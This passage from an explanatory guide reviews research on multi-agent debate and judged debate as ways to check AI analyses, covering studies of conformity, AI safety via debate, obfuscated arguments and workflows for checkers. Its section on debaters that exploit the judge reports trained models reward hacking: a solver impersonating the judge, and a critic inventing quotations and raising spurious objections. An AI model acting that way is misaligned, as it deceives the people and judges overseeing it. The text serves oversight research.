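The table compares a vote among five first answers with two rounds of debate in which every agent reads all the others' responses. The models are Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Qwen, vote | Qwen, debate | Llama, vote | Llama, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 94.0% | 88.7% | 87.3% | 79.3% |
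| Professional medicine | 79.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Formal logic | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 83.0% | 85.7% | 78.0% | 72.7% |
| Choosing the better of two replies (HH-RLHF) | 48.7% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Average | 76.9% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 69.3% |

Debate did worse than the vote on average, despite using 15 calls per question instead of five. For Qwen, the whole deficit comes from the two mathematics tests. On the other five, debate was level with the vote or slightly ahead, but each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so a difference of one or two points means little. On the last test, both models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing.

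More debate didn't help. After five rounds, the averages had fallen to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama, compared with 72.1% and 62.0% for single agents. Five Qwen agents therefore did worse after a long debate than one did alone. In smaller tests with Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4, debates in which every agent read all the others scored within about 1.5 points of the vote.

Choi and colleagues also tried to tilt the debate toward right answers. In one version, an agent kept its answer whenever it matched the majority in the previous round. This raised Qwen's average after two rounds to 76.3%, roughly what the vote achieved without debate. In another version, a program with the answer key stopped agents from changing an answer once it was right, and Qwen's average reached 82.9% after five rounds. This method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but the result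 shows that agents often found the right answer and then abandoned it in the ordinary debate.

### Right answers abandoned under pressure

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested whether weaker models would improve by debating stronger ones. They formed ten teams of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and gave each team 100 questions from each of three tests, repeating the experiment five times. The table shows the majority-vote accuracy of six of these teams before and after two rounds of debate.

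| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU (57 academic subjects) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
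| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Across all ten teams and three tests, accuracy fell in 21 of 30 cases. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the teams with Mistral, the weakest model, had some of the largest losses. The team with one of each model improved by 5.6 points on MMLU, but its 63.4% was still well below the 82.6% that GPT-4o mini scored by itself.

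When agents changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An agent with a right answer was most likely to abandon it when no other agent agreed. Some doubt is reasonable then, because an answer that nobody else gives is often wrong. But debate could add most to a vote in these cases, when one agent is right and the others are wrong.

Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure by telling the agents that they would be rewarded only for correct answers. The agents still abandoned right answers at least as often, and in many cases more often. Asking an agent to be correct does not by itself help it tell which of three arguments is sound.

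### Debate compared with revising alone

Agents may do better after a debate because they get another attempt rather than because they read other answers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated these effects by comparing debate with self-correction. Teams of ten identical agents answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each agent read the other nine agents' answers, while in the self-correction condition it saw only its own. The questions were school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and hard college-level questions (MMLU-Hard).

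Self-correction scored higher than debate for all three models on both tests, although the difference was not significant for Llama 3.1 8B. The figures for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama show what debate does to a vote:

| Test, model and condition | Average agent | Team's vote | Gain from voting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen, debate | 56.1% | 58.8% | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen, self-correction | 54.0% | 61.0% | 7.0 |
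| GSM-Hard, Llama, debate | 36.9% | 39.3% | 2.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama, self-correction | 32.2% | 41.0% | 8.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen, debate | 59.9% | 60.7% | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen, self-correction | 62.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama, debate | 43.8% | 45.0% | 1.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama, self-correction | 42.4% | 47.7% | 5.3 |

In three of the four comparisons, the average agent was more accurate after debating than after revising alone, so the agents did learn something from one another. But the team ended up less accurate, because debate also made their answers more alike and the vote therefore corrected fewer mistakes. After a debate on MMLU-Hard, an average of 90% of Qwen's agents gave the same answer, but that answer was right only 61% of the time.

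In a third condition, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard this way, significantly better than the 58.8% it scored in debates about the actual problem. The unrelated reasoning may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, so it was not a pure control, but the result gives little support to the idea that debaters benefit from each other's arguments.

The study's most dramatic figures come from Ministral 8B on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7% and self-correction 48.3%. Agents abandoned 70% of their right answers after reading other answers. The 70% figure is poor evidence of conformity, because the researchers had limited each reply to 350 tokens, and reading nine other answers made Ministral's replies longer. In a separate MMLU-Hard test with the same limit, 82% of its answers were unusable, largely because the model ran out of tokens. With a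 limit of 1,024 tokens on that test, debate trailed self-correction by only 3.3 points.

Debate also used from two to more than three times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because agents had to read one another's responses. Having each agent read two or four others instead of nine never made Qwen's debates outperform self-correction.

### Whether mixing models helps

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) compared five debate methods with single-agent baselines in 36 settings. Some of the debate methods were more elaborate, such as AgentVerse, in which one agent chooses specialist roles for a solver and three critics. Debate often failed to beat a single model reasoning step by step or voting over its own sampled answers. According to the study's text, Du and colleagues' method did worse than step-by-step reasoning on all nine tests, but in the results table it did better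 on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH.

The same study found that debate worked better when the agents were different models. The losses in Wynn and colleagues' mixed teams seem to conflict with this, but a different model brings its own weaknesses as well as new information. In one of those teams, the Mistral model added to two Llama agents answered only a third of the MMLU questions correctly. The earlier results on voting suggest choosing models that are different but similarly strong. Even then, the fair comparison is a vote among the same models without discussion, because mixing models can also improve that vote.

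### Attempts to repair debate

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, accept Choi and colleagues' theorem and propose two changes. The first is to start the debate with more varied answers. A program collects ten answers and picks five, including as many different answers as possible. If only one of the ten is right, a random five would miss it half the time, but the varied five will include it as long as the ten contain no more than five different answers.

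A varied start does not change how the agents respond to one another, so the debate is still a martingale. It can also make the starting point worse. If seven of the ten answers are right and the other three all differ, the varied five will contain three wrong answers and two right ones, so the right answer starts with 40% of the agents instead of about 70%. Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes that more distinct answers never lower the chance of success, which may not hold on such questions. In their experiments, the varied start alone beat an ordinary vote in eight of 12 comparisons, but on the full MMLU test it scored more than two points lower with both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

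The second change is to have agents state their confidence and to give confident answers more weight. This can break the martingale. Suppose three of the five agents that start with 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one answer correctly. Counting the answers equally leaves their belief at 0.60. If each right answer has a confidence of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.5, the new belief is (3 + 3 × 0.8) ÷ (5 + 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.5) = 5.4 ÷ 8.4 = 0.64. If the two confidence figures were swapped, the belief would instead fall to 0.56.

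The repair therefore depends on agents being more confident when they are right, and without special training they barely are. After debates on GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents reported an average confidence of 97.9%, but only 56.1% of them were right. Those that were right were only 2.4 points more confident than those that were wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents on questions with known answers, rewarding confidence that matched correctness. On hard questions, this raised the AUROC of Qwen's stated confidence from 0.58 to 0.75. They then trained the agents to use one another's confidence in debates, adding a reward for right answers.

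With both changes, debate beat the vote in all 12 comparisons, by an average of about two points. In 11 of the 12, it also beat a version trained to pick the best answer without using confidence, so confidence probably contributed something. But the training covered four of the six tests, and the vote in the comparison appears to come from untrained models. The debates also used 25 calls and five extra first answers, while the vote used five calls. A fairer test would compare the debates with a vote among 30 independent answers from the trained model. The method escapes the martingale by using information from the training answer keys about which answers tend to be right, so there is little reason to expect the same result from only adding "state your confidence" to a prompt.

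*iMAD* (2025), presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, starts a debate only where it is likely to help, and leaves the debate itself unchanged. A single agent answers the question and criticises its own answer, and a small classifier uses the result to decide whether to start a debate. Compared with five other methods, it used up to 92% fewer tokens and was up to 13.5% more accurate. These are its best results, so typical gains will be smaller. Skipping debates saves tokens, but it can improve accuracy only if debate helps on some questions and does harm on others, and if the classifier can tell which are which.

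Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of such differences. Debate tended to help more on harder tests, where the first answers varied more. Across individual debates, however, the correlation between variation in first answers and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. The correlation was statistically significant because there were more than 26,000 debates, but the number of different first answers barely predicts whether a particular debate will help.

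### Current reasoning models

These studies mostly tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that answer without reasoning at length first. Even the largest models tested, such as GPT-4, are now far behind the best available, so the losses can't be assumed to be the same size in current systems. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave reasoning models as an open question. In a preliminary test with Qwen2.5 32B, agents adopted the majority's answer even more often than the smaller models did, which suggests that using a larger model isn't enough to prevent conformity.

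A reasoning model may be better at finding flaws in another agent's argument, but it may also gain less from debate because it already considers alternatives before answering. The pushback tests in the last section gave mixed results. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers, while GPT-5.2 often gave them up. A checker who wants to use debate with a current model should first test it on questions with known answers and compare the results with a vote that uses the same number of calls.

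### What to read in a transcript

The final vote leaves out most of what a checker needs to know. Suppose five agents calculate the percentage fall in absences at Oakfield School, from 600 days to 450. Three divide the fall of 150 by the final figure and answer 33%, while two answer 25%. After the debate, all five give the same answer.

Suppose five agents calculate the percentage fall from 600 to 450, and two answer 25% while three answer 33%. Debate could bring all five to either answer. The three might correctly switch to 25% after another agent points out that a percentage fall is measured from the starting figure, and anyone can check that answer by dividing 150 by 600. But the two might instead switch to 33% because most of the others gave that answer, which would replace a visible disagreement with a unanimous mistake.

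The checker should therefore save the first answers and list every agent that later changed its mind, with its old answer, its new one and its reason for changing. As with the objections in the last section, a reason counts only if someone can check it. Expressions such as "I agree" and "skeptical" do not count, since an agent may have been trained to use them. Zhu and colleagues rewarded their agents for using these expressions because the agents had begun, during training, to ignore one another and output only an answer. Even a sound reason may not be what caused an agent to change its answer, so the checker should test the reason itself rather than count the agents that accepted it.

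Next, the checker should look at what the initial minority said and whether anyone answered it. If the minority changed its answer without giving a reason that can be checked, the checker should still test its objection against a source or a calculation. On questions with known answers, the checker can also count how often a correct minority persuaded the others and how often a correct majority gave way. If 100 debates corrected six wrong majorities but overturned nine correct ones, the group would end up with three fewer correct answers than if it had voted at the start.

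## Debate before a judge

The debates in the last section ended in a vote among the debaters. Judged debate instead leaves the decision to a judge, who may know much less than the debaters do.

### Why a lie should be hard to defend

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the original version of debate before a judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person then picks the model that gave the most true and useful information as the winner of this zero-sum game. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle.

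"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, but can assess both once a debater raises them. Each debater gives only its best reply, so the debate follows a single line of argument and stays short, and nobody has to list everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures.

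A debate can also settle a calculation that is too long for the judge. Suppose the attendance register at Oakfield School has 1,024 entries, and a debater claims that they add up to 450 days of absence. Its opponent disagrees. The first debater must now give a total for each half of the register, and the judge checks that the two add up to 450. If 450 is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and the opponent picks it. After ten halvings a single entry remains, which the judge can look up. If the first debater told the truth throughout, its opponent never has a false total to pick. (Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count prime numbers.)

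Irving and colleagues describe the potential gain in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. A judge limited to quick calculations can verify answers to problems in a class called NP if someone supplies a short proof. The same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, by refereeing a perfect debate. This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and they call it an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) later presented rules under which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

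The 2018 paper's one experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit an image showed, each revealing pixels to a weak classifier that acted as the judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. But the debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested whether they could choose good evidence, not whether a judge can recognise a false argument.

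### Choosing the rules

Researchers can assign the sides or let the debaters choose. Assigned sides guarantee that the judge hears a case for each answer, but one debater may have to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, and chatbots often refuse to argue for answers they treat as wrong. When debaters choose, one model proposes an answer and a critic agrees or disagrees. The critic is not forced to disagree, but it will agree if it makes the same mistake as the proposer.

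Debaters can speak in turn or simultaneously. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write each round's arguments at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second. They also ran every debate with the order of the arguments swapped.

If the debaters have a document that the judge can't see, a program can check that their quotations appear in it. The judge then doesn't have to take a debater's word for what the document contains, although a genuine quotation may still be irrelevant or out of context. More rounds let debaters answer each other's objections but give the judge more to read.

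How useful debate appears depends on the baseline. One baseline is the judge's accuracy alone, which reflects what the judge already knew. Another is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and the judge may be able to question it. Researchers usually assign the correct answer half the time, so a judge that believed every consultant would be 50% accurate, however much it knew at the start. Debate can therefore beat consultancy without improving on the judge alone. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the model chooses which answer to defend.

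### Early experiments and the hidden text

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one- and two-turn debates on hard reading-comprehension questions, with people as both debaters and judges. The debates did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Julian Michael and colleagues reported better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read a passage that the judges could not. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

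Akbir Khan and colleagues at Anthropic then got useful debates from language models by making the models more persuasive. Model judges that had not seen the story being debated were right 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 54% in tests without one, according to Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*.

Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and science questions that the judge could read in full. Quanta Magazine reports that debate always improved accuracy. This is probably a comparison with consultancy, because Carro and colleagues report that the study found debate did not consistently beat judges who answered alone when there was no hidden text.

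Hiding the text from the judge makes debate look good because the debaters can supply evidence that the judge lacks. Suppose a judge has to decide whether Oakfield's breakfast club reduced absences in the spring term, but can't see the school's records. If a debater quotes a line saying that the club served no meals until May, that line practically settles the question, and the judge needs no help with reasoning. A judge without the text also starts close to guessing, which leaves a lot of room to improve. These results are most relevant to someone who has thousands of pages to check and can't read them all. They are weaker evidence of whether debate would help a checker who has read the documents and doubts the inference.

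### What debate did for human judges

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on the idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements over three rounds, with no hidden text and a limit of 100 words per turn.

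The study had 507 human participants in five experiments. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants chose a statement before the debate or consultancy and again afterwards. The p-values in the table are adjusted for the number of comparisons.

| Experiment | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
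| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

The first row gives the study's main result. Its percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Guessing would give 50%, so the group started below chance. Its final score has a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. The debate corrected significantly more answers than it made wrong, but it did not make people reliable judges of these topics.

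The consultancy group did not improve, but it had started ten points higher than the debate group. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance with groups of this size. The study is therefore evidence that people learn from a debate, but weaker evidence that they learn more from a debate than from a consultant.

Judges who were more confident were more often right. When Carro and colleagues pooled the single judges with those who went on to discuss the debate, 61.3% of the judgments after the debate were right. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, 74.0% were right. A checker who asks colleagues to judge a debate should record how confident they are and review the cases where they are unsure.

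An earlier study found a clearer advantage for debate over consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

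Their results also show how often judges changed right and wrong answers. The table adds the flip-rate ratio from the section on pushback.

| Judge's confidence at the start | Method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Debate | 61.5% | 11.8% | 5.2 |
| Low | Consultancy | 53.6% | 40.7% | 1.3 |
| Moderate | Debate | 50.0% | 20.2% | 2.5 |
| Moderate | Consultancy | 46.5% | 35.6% | 1.3 |
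| Strong | Debate | 33.3% | 13.1% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Consultancy | 41.9% | 26.7% | 1.6 |

Debate outperformed consultancy because judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. The two methods corrected wrong answers at roughly the same rate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge gave the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Hearing an opponent evidently makes it easier for judges to resist a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

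### Mixed results for model judges

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge the debates. The table shows six of the models they tested without telling them what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
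| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate significantly raised the accuracy of one judge, GPT-5.2, and significantly lowered that of the small Gemma model, to the level of guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with debate, but that drop could be due to chance. A consultant lowered Claude's accuracy by a similar amount, from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The larger models probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they had little to learn from the debaters. To leave more room for improvement, the researchers told judges to adopt a true or false belief about each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, while Claude barely changed. But the researchers told the models both to stay true to the assigned belief and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some of the results may reflect how each model handled that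 conflict.

The COVID-19 study seems more favourable to model judges. With debate, models given personas with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without personas and 70.1% for human judges. However, these are final scores, and a model that could answer correctly without the debate would score well whatever the debaters argued. In Carro and colleagues' study, too, most models without assigned beliefs finished well above the people, but a model can judge more accurately than a person and still improve less with debate.

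### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on tasks where the judge could see everything. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

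The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying right solutions and wrong ones. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarising what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
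|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the one for Qwen3.5 122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge kept checking after the critic's input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Because the two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, the study can't show which one matters more.

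Most of the benefit came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the same. In the first section's terms, recall rose without a matching rise in false alarms.

Rebuttals added little. In the successful pairs, a judge that saw only the solution and one critique gave the same verdict as a judge that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Someone checking a single analysis can therefore skip the later rounds, which leaves a process similar to the review by a second model described earlier.

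The judges' scores were also within three points of the critics' scores. A checker that could trust the critic would have done about as well using the critic's verdict alone. The judge is there in case the critic is mistaken or dishonest, but these critics were not instructed to mislead anyone.

Together with the earlier experiments, these results suggest that debate helps when the debaters have something the judge lacks, such as a document or more skill at spotting errors, and the judge can check what they supply. A judge that is far too weak can't do this checking, which may explain Gemma's collapse, while a judge nearly as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them, which may explain Claude Sonnet 4's result. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is moderate, but they never varied that gap by itself, and GPT-5.2's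 gain doesn't fit the idea neatly.

In an hour or two, a checker can test whether debate is likely to help by using questions with known answers. The checker records how often the critic is right about a proposed answer and how often the judge is right without the critic. If the critic isn't clearly more accurate, the debate adds little.

### Looking for the crux

Debaters who are not allowed to concede will keep defending a wrong answer after their opponent has refuted it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets debaters change their answers. Two models that disagree read each other's arguments and identify the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge gives the final answer.

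The researchers tested this on 620 expert-level questions that one of the two models had answered correctly and the other had not. The averages below are for two weak judges, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Two models that argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, alone | 64.6% |

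One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. Judges scored no better than that with debate, and they scored worse than when they were shown two separate sets of arguments, so the models' attacks on one another did not help these judges.

Disagreement resolution looks much better, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. The two models reached agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, then accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases, whether it was right or wrong. The method moves the decision from the judge to the two models, which in effect hold a small version of the debates in the last section. It also scored slightly lower on average than the stronger model alone, although nobody would know in advance which model was stronger. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest and reason reliably.

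With stronger judges, the order reversed and debate led by about three points. Disagreement resolution may therefore suit a judge that can't follow the arguments, while a more capable judge can learn from the conflict.

The crux, the question on which the models' answers depend, is useful even to a checker who ignores the models' final agreement. Suppose one model credits the breakfast club at Oakfield with the fall in absences and another does not. If both say their answer depends on whether absences there fall every spring, the checker knows to ask for absence records from earlier years.

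### Arguments too long to refute

In the attendance register example, the opponent could add up the entries and see which half was wrong. But a debater may give an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. A December 2020 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, described this as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

A dishonest argument can be much harder to refute than to make. Suppose a debater supports a false forecast with a chain of 100 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent has good reason to doubt the forecast but doesn't know where the error is. If the opponent challenges a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the wrong one, and otherwise the judge sees it attack a sound step. The judge can't just reject every long argument, because a correct chain of 100 steps would look the same.

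In reply, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol called prover-estimator debate in 2025. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that smaller claim.

The estimator can express doubt about an argument without locating the flaw. If it gives each of 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. A prover that can't identify the wrong step can't easily show that any particular estimate is inaccurate.

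The researchers prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only for arguments that are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The chain of 100 essential steps is not stable, because raising the estimated probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole chain holds from 37% to 90%. The protocol is more promising for arguments with several independent lines of support. None of the experiments in this section used the protocol. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how debate training might produce honest systems, still relies on an assumption about obfuscated arguments.

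The remedy for someone checking an analysis is to limit the length of the argument before the debate begins. If the author, human or model, can't reduce the argument to a few steps that a critic could test, the critic's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists.

### Debaters that exploit the judge

A debater can also win by using the judge's weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident answers. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that train models to win debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model accepted its solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task well.)

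Without a critic, the solver learned to impersonate the judge in its solutions. By 60% through training, it did this almost every time, and the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. Adding a critic largely prevented this. The judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A solver trained with the answer key reached 77.3%.

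But the critic also learned bad habits. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. It then learned to point out steps the solver had skipped, but also to complain about harmless ambiguities in the question. When one version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it earned a reward only when the judge rejected the solution. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

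Letting the solver reply to the critic helped the weakened judge but made no difference to the ordinary one. A rebuttal may therefore be useful when the judge can't verify the critique alone, though Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals in their tests.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a Qwen model and easier problems. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In both studies, training to win made the critic's objections less reliable as signs of a real error. Kenton and colleagues also used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. That critic improved only slowly, which suggests that it is not always easy to convince a weak judge of a true objection.

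Voudouris and colleagues argue that diverse juries could be harder to exploit, because a trick that works on one judge may not work on the others. Carro and colleagues found some support for juries of people. When they combined several people's answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve the human judges' answers further.

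The accuracy of a jury of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49.0% to 44.0% when they had to discuss the debate and reach a consensus. When they could keep their own answers, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge juries drawn from different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but those judges also had different personas, so the gain may not come from the mixture of models. No debater in the study had been trained to exploit a judge, so the results measure how accurate juries are, not how well they resist manipulation.

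### False beliefs that both debaters share

Debate depends on at least one debater knowing, or being able to discover, what is wrong with the other's answer. In most of these experiments, both debaters were copies of the same model and had the same gaps in knowledge. Elasky and colleagues found that their critics erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom by inventing objections to right ones. When a critic endorses a wrong solution, the judge may become more confident in it.

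Assigning the sides ensures that someone argues for the true answer, but a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs. If both debaters hold the same false belief, the one assigned to the truth will tend to make the weaker case. Using two different models helps only as far as their errors differ, and those errors often overlap, as the section on agreement showed.

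A debate also cannot reveal a fact that neither side has. Suppose Oakfield began in January to count pupils who arrive before ten o'clock as present. One debater attributes the fall in absences to the breakfast club, and the other attributes it to a milder winter. Both assume the register is accurate, so the judge chooses between two explanations for a fall that may never have happened. The checker would have to ask the school how it records absences to learn about the change.

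## Running the checks together on one analysis

Debating every claim in a long analysis would take too long. A checker can instead screen all the claims quickly, correct the errors this exposes, and keep the slower checks for the few claims the conclusion depends on.

### A working order

Suppose an analysis contains 40 claims, and its recommendation depends on five of them. The checker finds those five by asking whether the recommendation would still hold if each claim were false. Before running any model check, the checker should look up anything that takes only a minute to confirm, such as whether a cited book exists.

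| Step | Input | Model calls | Stop when | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare answers | A question for each of the 40 claims, with the source documents | 80 (40 answers, 40 comparisons with the analysis) | Each claim has one answer; ask again only if the question was ambiguous | Question, model version, both answers |
| 2. Review the text | The whole analysis, the original request and the sources | 2 (one from each of two models) | Both lists are complete | Each fault, the passage it concerns, and whether it proved real |
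| 3. Edit the question | The five main claims | 150 (for each claim, 10 reruns, 10 paraphrases and 10 runs with a key premise reversed) | The planned runs are finished | Expected and actual answers |
| 4. Ask for objections | The five main claims and their opposites | 10 | Someone has checked every objection that can be checked | Each objection and the evidence that settled it |
| 5. Debate before a judge | Two claims still in dispute | 12 (two debaters, up to three rounds) | The judge can settle the crux, or three rounds have passed | The crux, and the judge's answer and confidence before and after |

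That makes 254 calls, most of them in the third step, where a program can count the answers. A debate takes fewer calls, but a person has to read the transcript and judge it. Multi-agent debate has no step of its own because a vote with the same number of calls usually did as well or better in the tests described earlier.

The checker should decide beforehand how many runs to do in the third step. Someone who keeps rerunning a question until the answers look stable may stop at a point where they agree only by chance.

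Running the models is cheap. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, paid about 30 cents per paper for GPT-5.5 to review ten psychology papers, and got about 51 comments on each. Even at a minute per comment, reading them would take about 51 minutes per paper, and that time would cost far more than the review.

### Forty claims, eight of them wrong

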